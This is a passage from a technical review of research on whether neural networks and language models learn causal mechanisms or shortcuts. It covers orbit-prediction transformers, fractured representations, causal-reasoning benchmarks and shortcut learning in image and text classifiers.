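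They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Its predictions were poor. To see whether the predictions followed some other law, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

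Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules that vary with the data. The five formulas are weaker evidence of separate rules than they appear, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly noise. The formulas do show that the network's predictions were far from Newton's law. The test was also difficult because the network could not infer a planet's mass from positions, since that mass hardly affects the planet's own orbit. The researchers compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

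A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and 10 of the 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and none followed Newton's law. However, the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognize that as well as do the calculation.

### When a network learns forces instead of ellipses

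Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the same transformer and traced part of its failure to how it received coordinates. Its designers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. These tokens start out with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly: a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network can't calculate a force that depends on it. However, its excellent predictions suggest that it could distinguish nearby positions in some other way, and Liu and colleagues accept that it might encode a better map in nonlinear form.

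They studied the problem with simulated waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. In a larger experiment, reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 improved the map dramatically.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes neighbouring points similar from the start. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that errors built up because each prediction became part of the input for the next, until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from small errors. It then predicted orbits better than the best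 networks with bins, whatever the amount of data.

Better predictions still did not lead to Newton's law. When the network was given the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). The network had enough of the orbit to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

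Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions, and the result reversed. The R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to predict the next one for someone who knows the force. For a short time step Δt and a sun of mass M, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) − GM Δt² × r(now)/|r(now)|³

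The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. With so little of the orbit visible, calculating that last term is the natural way to make an accurate prediction.

So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, can represent either the shape of the path or the force that produces it. The difference would matter if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. The law of gravity would give the planet's new path, while a network that had learned ellipses would have no basis for predicting it. But training on ordinary orbits doesn't favor learning forces over shapes, and the network given 100 positions predicted better, because fitting a long stretch of orbit averages out noise.

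This reply answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues found the force with linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe, so their suggestion that a network with forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations is speculation. Their problem was also easier, because every simulated sun had the same mass and the force therefore depended only on the planet's position. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew that two are enough under Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown process would not know how much history to hide from the network.

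The taxi study and the orbit experiments suggest that whether transformers learn mechanisms or surface patterns depends on what the data cover, how the inputs are encoded and how much of the past is included in the context. Large language models receive numbers as tokens and have very long contexts, both of which made forces harder to learn in the orbit experiments.

### Equal outputs, different insides

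Two networks can produce identical outputs and still differ in how well they adapt to new tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Visitors chose the images they liked, and the site generated mutated versions of the networks behind them, a process that in one line of breeding led to an image of a skull.

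The researchers gave a second network the same layout and new random weights, then trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. The skull it produced looked identical to the original. Each unit responds to every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they were a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull matched only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the image.

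Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several unconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with things that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent on the observed data but imply different outcomes under an intervention.

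There is some evidence that differences in how networks represent the same function affect later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand to compute y = |x|, a V-shaped line, so that a single weight could change the slope on both sides. They compared these with networks that had learned the same line by gradient descent. They repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds towards a different slope and back, using only the right-hand side, and then checked the left. The hand-built networks preserved the left-hand side much better. Bred networks had a similar advantage when fine-tuned on part of an image. The advantage depended on the changes being small and compatible, since too large a change in slope broke the shared structure.

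The evidence from language models is more anecdotal. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 seems to have organized arithmetic by the settings in which people count things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but it may have learned either one general procedure or separate procedures for more cases. In 2025, ChatGPT could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Each example rests on only a few attempts, and the differences could have other causes, such as a shortage of pictures of apes' hands in the training data.

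The skull is also an unusually favourable case for the hypothesis, because people had selected the original for its appealing regularities and the second network was trained on only that one image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, though they think it could also just accumulate more fragments.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that the result also depends on architecture. When they kept the sparse wiring of the bred networks, reset the other weights and trained them by gradient descent, some of the symmetrical features returned. They also produced such features in densely connected networks by removing units that duplicated others and retraining. This worked best at a particular number of layers, which varied from image to image. They scored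 each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognizable to a vision model. The best trained networks scored 0.18 to 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.86 for the bred ones. Gradient descent can therefore find partly unified representations, but in these experiments it needed the bred networks' wiring or the removal of duplicate units.

Two researchers from the original study have since found a way to provide such help during training. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second network learns to compress the first network's activity, and the first receives a penalty for activity that is hard to compress. They tested it on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, where small transformers typically memorize the training problems long before they can solve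 new ones. A typical transformer took 98,000 steps to solve new problems without the penalty, and 8,000 with the fastest version of it. That version needs a fixed place for every possible input, so it can't be used on ordinary text, and the method hasn't been tried on large language models.

Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on language models mixed. The orderly curves for colours and weekdays suggest unified representations. As counterevidence, they cite a finding that GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when the prompt was changed without altering its meaning. They suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones of topics with little. If so, a model might apply one account of opioid overdose to heroin and morphine, which people write about often, but treat a newly reported nitazene as a separate case.

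## What models learn about causes from text

A network trained on planetary positions has to infer what bends an orbit, whereas the text used to train a language model often states causal facts outright, as in "smoking causes cancer". A language model can therefore learn facts about mechanisms the same way it learns any other usage, by learning which words tend to follow "smoking causes".

A model can answer a causal question correctly in three ways. It may repeat a fact from its training text, such as that naloxone reverses heroin overdoses. It may apply a causal rule to premises in the prompt, such as inferring that A causes C because A causes B and B causes C, whatever the letters stand for. Or it may infer the effect of an intervention that nobody has described, such as giving naloxone for an overdose of a newly made opioid. Most of the evidence below comes from models' answers rather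 than their activations, so it is more direct evidence of what models can do than of how they organize concepts.

### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models only repeat causal facts. Its argument starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which a learner needs causal assumptions to determine the effects of interventions from purely observational data.

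Their example is a correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head, which wealth probably explains. In their simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, an even chance of winning many prizes. A poor country does neither. This gives

P(many prizes) = 1/4

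P(many prizes | eats a lot of chocolate) = 1/2

P(many prizes | do(eats a lot of chocolate)) = 1/4

where "do" marks an intervention, such as a government handing out chocolate. Someone with a table of chocolate and prizes could calculate the first two numbers but not the third, because the table would look the same if chocolate produced laureates.

People also write causal facts down. For a model trained on text, the sentence "wealth explains both" is another observation, and it supplies the assumption that the table lacks. Similarly, someone could infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements on mountains, or read it on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem.

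The last premise of the argument in "Causal Parrots" is a conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. The paper concludes that models recite causal knowledge and can't be causal themselves.

The conclusion depends on the conjecture, which the theorem doesn't support. The theorem implies that causal assumptions must come from some source, but a learner could still combine assumptions it has read into new conclusions. Zečević and colleagues accept that fully testing the conjecture is probably infeasible, since it would require tracing the facts back to the training text. They tested only how well models answered questions.

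GPT-3, Luminous and OPT correctly answered 20% to 50% of 20 questions about chains of causes. GPT-4 answered them all correctly, possibly because the questions were already online when OpenAI trained it. In a further test, Zečević and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and seven of nine about familiar ones. GPT-4 can't have learned what a Quab causes from its training text, so it seems to have applied a rule, though six questions is a small sample.

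### Familiar names as clues

The early results that most impressed people came from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, in which the task is to identify the cause. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models were highly accurate at this. The models received only the variables' names, whereas statistical methods work from the measurements. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), a survey, describes this use of names and context as an advantage of language models. It helps someone who wants the answer, but it makes the task a test of recall.

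Models may also have memorized the benchmarks. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) asked models to reconstruct widely used causal graphs and concluded that the results cast doubt on those benchmarks. *DMCD* (2026), which presents a method that combines variable descriptions with statistics, found no evidence that its results came from memorized graphs. However, a model can identify altitude as a cause of temperature without having memorized a benchmark.

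A more direct test is to replace the variables' names with placeholders such as X₁. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this with CLadder, a benchmark of yes/no questions that a program generates from small causal graphs. In one question, an alarm might ring for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of those who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. With placeholders, average accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 64.2% to 57.5% in nine large open-weight models, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In five smaller models, the drop was largest on topics where people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points).

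Some of these drops have other explanations. The replacement garbled some questions, including one that asked whether "X₂ coffee" would increase the chance of "ringing X₁". Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders don't simply make questions harder, because the smaller models' accuracy didn't fall on questions about plain observations. But those models were already guessing on these questions (50.8% correct), so their accuracy had little room to fall. On CRASS, a benchmark of everyday "what if" questions, the large models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% when the researchers replaced every noun. This removed information needed to answer the questions, such as which object is made of glass when X₁ falls on X₂.

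The models also had to answer in a single word. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. More recent models seem to lose nothing. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. It scored 94.7% on new CLadder questions, 94.1% on a set with nonsense names and 95.2% on a set whose facts contradicted common sense.

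So GPT-5.5 doesn't need familiar names, but it may rely on other clues. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as the length of the question and which of its first two probabilities was larger, and it scored 87%. Deleting the causal graph, the background conditions or both from the questions lowered the scores of five frontier models by at most 4.2 points. Even when the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

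That can't be the whole explanation, since switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 81.4% to 94.7%, which suggests that some calculation helps. The small drop in score from deleting the graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing two probabilities is enough to answer many of the questions correctly. On CounterBench, another benchmark with abstract names, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a failure to generalize. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and the random forest trained on CLadder got 79%, so the wording or conventions of CounterBench may be partly responsible.

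### Learning from other people's experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns data collected by observing a system without changing it, but much of what people write describes what happened when someone changed something. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the data in a scientific paper remain interventional even for a reader who did not run the experiment. The same is true of a programmer's account of finding a bug.

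They also argue that a purely passive learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting. Suppose the learner watches an expert change every variable in turn, then use the results to reach a goal. The first phase is a fixed routine, so it is easy to imitate. After carrying it out on a new system, the learner has the information it needs about that system's causes and can, in principle, choose the right action.

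To test this, they trained a small transformer to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network could experiment for five steps before it had to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations. It could not have been repeating an effect of D on E from its training data, because D had no such effect there.

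A second experiment shows that explanations can determine which feature a network uses when the data leave this ambiguous. Networks learned to pick the odd object out when it differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three features could have identified it. When the features later no longer coincided, networks that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, while those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture.

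Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which a feature such as colour or shape mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment to find the answer when texture mattered instead, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results show that passive training can produce more than recitation, but not how much models learn from ordinary text. The network watched a near-perfect expert work on systems with a handful of variables. Lampinen and colleagues found that observing the new system was not enough and that the network had to intervene on it. They also selected the examples they gave Chinchilla by how well the examples worked.

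### Whether varied text can replace varied circumstances

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary training is a variant of the experimental method. He starts from the method of difference. If flipping one switch turns on a light while all the other switches stay the same, that switch makes a difference to the light. In a language model, the earlier words correspond to the switches and the next word to the light.

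Suppose the training text contains the sentences "The English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "The English word 'dog' translates to the French 'chien'". A model that predicts the same last word for both will get one of them wrong. If another sentence replaces "word" with "token" and still ends in "Hund", a model that changes its prediction because of the replacement will also make an error. Training reduces these errors, so it should gradually teach the model which words affect the translation.

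Pietsch extends this to causes in the world with an example in which rain makes streets wet and people wear raincoats 95% of the time when streets are wet. A model that predicts wet streets from raincoats will sometimes be wrong, while one that uses rain will always be right, so training should teach a model to ignore the raincoats.

This works only if the text mentions the rain. When a passage mentions raincoats but not the weather, raincoats are the best available clue that the street is wet, and training will reward a model for using them, even though handing out raincoats on a dry day would not wet the street. The method of difference requires everything else that matters to stay the same, which Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition. He argues that the preceding text usually contains enough to predict the next word. Even if it does, the condition then holds for words and may still fail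 for the things they describe, since writers leave out causes that they don't know or think obvious.

Pietsch's own mathematics points the same way. Let y be the share of cases in which a given word follows some context, and x the probability that the model gives it. Over N cases, the training error is

−Ny ln x − N(1 − y) ln(1 − x)

which is smallest when x = y. The ideal model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its text. In the chocolate example, those frequencies give 1/2, the probability of many prizes in a country that happens to eat a lot of chocolate, unless some of the text discusses what would happen if people ate more.

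Pietsch accepts that the method finds definitional connections as readily as causal ones. "Hund" follows "German" because of a convention among speakers, and a model could learn that codeine is a Class B drug in the same way. He adds that the structure in text matches the world only if the training text is suitable. The most suitable text is probably a report of a controlled experiment. In a report that patients on a drug recovered and patients on a placebo did not, the difference in wording corresponds to a difference the experimenters made while keeping everything else the same. In most other text, the wording varies for many reasons at once.

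### Problems that no text describes

Researchers can rule out recitation by inventing a causal system and letting a model experiment on it. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 6,727 such problems, using random strings as variable names. The models had a limited budget for observing or intervening, and had to find which variables directly affect an outcome Y and by how much. If X₁ affects Y only through X₂, changing X₁ will still change Y, so a model has to hold X₂ fixed while changing X₁ to discover that X₁ has no direct effect.

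The models rarely ran controlled experiments of this kind. In problems with linear effects, they ran none except at the highest budget, where only 15% of attempts included any. Raising the budget 125-fold still increased the share of correct causal structures from 17% to 78%, mainly because the models tried more variables. When the researchers gave one mid-range model the results of properly controlled experiments, it found the right structure in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 when it got the same amount of data from poorly controlled experiments.

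Liu and colleagues trace 94% of the errors in linear problems to the design of experiments rather than the interpretation of results. Yet in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, the models already had enough data to identify the direct causes but didn't do the necessary statistics. The models could interpret clean results, but they often failed to design experiments that produced them or to analyze the messier data they had.

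Two smaller evaluations both found that recovering a mechanism is hard. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) measured how well models recovered the arrows of a causal graph. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, compared with 42.7% for a classical algorithm and 23.6% for random graphs. The paper treats these scores as a calibration of the benchmark, because random guessing does too well on it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored correct predictions separately from recovery of the underlying mechanism, and found that models often stopped experimenting too early.

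Other benchmarks alter real scientific laws, so familiar knowledge becomes misleading. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 classical laws and an altered version of each. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, received four observations and had to state the exact formula. They succeeded on 58.6% of attempts with the real laws and never with the altered ones. For relations published after the models' training data ended, the success rate was 21.3% with the real versions and 8.9% with the altered ones.

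Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws interfere with learning new ones. A simpler explanation is that four observations are too few to determine an unfamiliar formula, and that models succeeded on the classical laws by recognizing them. The smaller gap for recent relations fits this explanation. Letting models choose their own experiments raised GPT-6 Astra's result on the altered versions of recent relations from 9.7% to 16.7%, but lowered the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's from 8.3% to 1.4%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models found the published form, but none found the complete law that the researchers had hidden in the data.

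### What the mathematical proofs add

Models have produced mathematics that goes far beyond anything in their training text. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

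Pietsch suggests in a footnote that language models need a proof assistant, a program that checks each step, to reach the rigour of elaborate proofs. But OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, a day before the proof was translated into the proof-checking language Lean.

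These proofs are much better evidence that models can derive new conclusions from given premises than any causal benchmark is. If a model knew how tightly a new opioid binds to its receptor and how naloxone competes with that opioid, the same ability could help the model work out a dose.

But the answer to a mathematical problem follows from the definitions, whereas no definition determines how tightly a new opioid binds. Tight and loose binding are both logically possible, and only a measurement, or a reliable report of one, can show which is true. A proof assistant can't show this either, because it would accept a correct deduction from one of SciGame's altered laws as readily as one from the real law.

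## Shortcut learning: when a convenient cue stands in for the cause

A language model may be trained on many texts that say codeine is an opioid and still answer a question about a codeine overdose based on the words that usually surround cough syrup. Those words act as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails to when conditions change. Usage contexts supply many such cues because a text's topic, tone and phrasing tend to correlate with the facts it describes. Researchers learned how networks pick up shortcuts mainly by studying image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and older language models such as BERT, but some recent tests include GPT-4o and GPT-5.

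### Cows and camels

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Its designers then test it on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

| | Training photographs | Test photographs | Answer from shape | Answer from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | 0 | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 500 | cow | camel |
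| Camel on grass | 0 | 500 | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | 500 | 0 | camel | camel |
| Accuracy before the swap | | | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after the swap | | | 100% | 0% |

The training photographs give no reason to prefer one rule to the other, so the outcome depends on how the network learns. Let x be the shape of the animal, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Let z be the background, +3 for grass and −3 for sand, since a background fills most of the picture and gives a stronger signal. A very simple network computes

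score = ax + bz

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Gradient descent starts with both weights near zero and increases each one in proportion to the strength of its cue, so b grows three times as fast as a. By the time a reaches 1, b has reached 3, and a cow on grass scores 1 + 9 = 10. A cow on sand scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the network calls it a camel. More training won't correct this, because the two cues never disagree in the training photographs. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the same example into a test problem for learning algorithms, with a background signal 100 times as strong as the animal's.

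If 5% of the animals stood on the other background, the background would predict the animal correctly only 95% of the time, and shape would be the better cue. Networks often rely on the background even then. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give two reasons, which they proved for linear classifiers and tested on larger networks.

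One reason is that common combinations dominate early training. At the start, the network is about equally wrong on every photograph, so each one changes the weights by a similar amount. In the example, the push on the background weight is (0.95 − 0.05) × 3 = 2.7, versus 1 for shape. The exceptions later push the other way, but learning slows as the network fits the training data. The background's contribution relative to shape's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving its value at step 1,000 would take until about step one million.

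To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appeared once with a misleading cue and once with a helpful one. They then duplicated the images with the helpful cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained with them relied more on the cue.

The other reason is that some cows are hard to recognize. A classifier that uses only shape needs large weights to get every photograph right, and larger ones as the dataset grows and includes more hard cases. If it uses the background for the common combinations, it needs shape only for the few exceptions, which takes smaller weights overall. With enough training, the linear classifiers in the study approach the solution with the smallest weights, which uses the background.

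### Common cues and easy cues

A common cue can keep its advantage even after training has finished. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data that fall into separate clusters, such as birds over water and birds over land. In the simplest case, a fully trained linear network gives the cue that marks a cluster a weight of

w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the strength of its cue and V is the average variation within clusters. If m and V are both 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the images gets a weight of 0.32 and a cluster with 2.5% gets 0.02. If V is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal (1.00 and 0.96). So common cues dominate when the images within each cluster vary a lot, as real photographs do. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in ResNet-18.

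How much a network relies on a cue also depends on how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease the cue's availability, and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer. They trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, whose colours both gave evidence about the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on its colour more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even if the square's colour was more reliable.

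In related experiments with artificial data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards available cues, and linear networks had very little. The linear network in the cow and camel arithmetic relied more on the stronger cue. The results probably differ because the artificial data contained many exceptions, which allow a linear network to correct its early reliance on that cue.

Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour made ResNet-18 more accurate on birds in unusual places, such as waterbirds on land.

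Ordinary test scores can hide a shortcut because test data usually contain the same correlations as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) found a range of settings in which a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the test error while making the model rely more on the misleading cue.

### Texture and word overlap

The best-known shortcut in image recognition is texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They counted how many answers matched each cue and calculated

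shape bias = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)]

People usually answered by shape, but ResNet-50 answered by texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Later studies qualified this result. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, generally had less texture bias. The test also has flaws. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the "texture" contains outlines of the object it came from. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing background texture from the test pictures raised the shape bias about as much as training networks on pictures with altered textures did.

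In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues suppressed shape, texture or colour separately instead of setting the cues against each other. They found that convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, rely mainly on small local pieces of shape. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance substantially. The preferred cue also varied by field, with medical-imaging models relying most on colour and models of satellite and aerial images relying more on texture. Training with language may help too, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture towards shape in image models trained this way.

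Language models used a similar shortcut in inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, the second sentence often follows when all its words appear in the first. But "The nurse was called by the patient" does not imply "The nurse called the patient". In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published HANS, a test set of sentence pairs on which this shortcut is unreliable.

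In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) repeated the test with two older models. BERT scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was trained on much more text, scored 74.5%.

More training text did not help with every shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to detect toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are correlated with toxicity. They divided the comments by the group mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst category was 55.7%, and BERT's was 59.0%.

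### Encoded but not relied on

A network does not necessarily rely on every correlation in its training data. One correlation in the inference data is that the word "never" is more common in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten such patterns. They had GPT-4o remove each pattern from sentence pairs without changing the right answer, then measured how much the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest correlations, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller than measured.

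Conversely, a network can encode the intended feature but rely on something else. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this by training ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird at different rates. They tested each network on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey ones. The table shows accuracy on the kind of bird, or combination of bird and background, where the network did worst.

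| Training images with matching background | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it did badly when tested on them. With the background removed, it recognized birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. So it had learned what the birds look like, but gave the background more weight.

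Those weights are largely in the last layer, which adds up the features the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a standard Waterbirds network fixed and retrained the last one on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the bird when the two match in most test images.

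*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found a similar improvement, from 72.9% to 92.6%, but questioned whether retraining removes the influence of every unwanted feature on the network's predictions.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had features for recognizing birds before training on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing in smaller networks trained from scratch. Each image had a simple digit at the top and a harder picture below, and both indicated the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network relied on the digit alone and got every image in the worst group wrong. A linear probe could still identify the lower picture from the network's activations when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was less successful with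 photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit failed to match the label in just 1% of training images, the probe worked well for all three kinds of picture.

Retraining the last layer works less well for some shortcuts. It raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81%. Ravuru and Srivastava report that retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy in the toxicity task from 59.0% to 71.8%. In the inference task, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without a comparable gain in robustness. They suggest that the relevant syntactic information is spread too widely for a new last layer to reweight.

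A network can encode a feature without relying on it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the network lacks it. Researchers therefore need to report separately what a network encodes and what it relies on. The distinction also affects the remedy, because a model that encodes the right feature may need only a few examples in which the shortcut fails, while one that doesn't has to learn the feature. In both cases, someone has to identify the shortcut to choose those examples. The next section covers methods that avoid this step by seeking predictors that hold across several environments.

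### Sentence patterns that stand for a subject

Language models can associate a subject area with the grammar of the sentences people usually use to discuss it. To test this, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area.

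| Accuracy | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern, same words | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Usual pattern, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Pattern from another subject | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly changed the answers, but using a pattern from another subject roughly halved the accuracy. The largest model was no more robust to this change than the smallest. The models also failed when given random words, so they did not rely on the pattern alone.

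The experiment's design made the shortcut unusually useful. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers wrote vague sentences like "Paris has an established relationship with France". The pattern was therefore the main clue in the wording about which fact to supply, so it was reasonable for a model to rely on it. The experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often they learn it from ordinary text.

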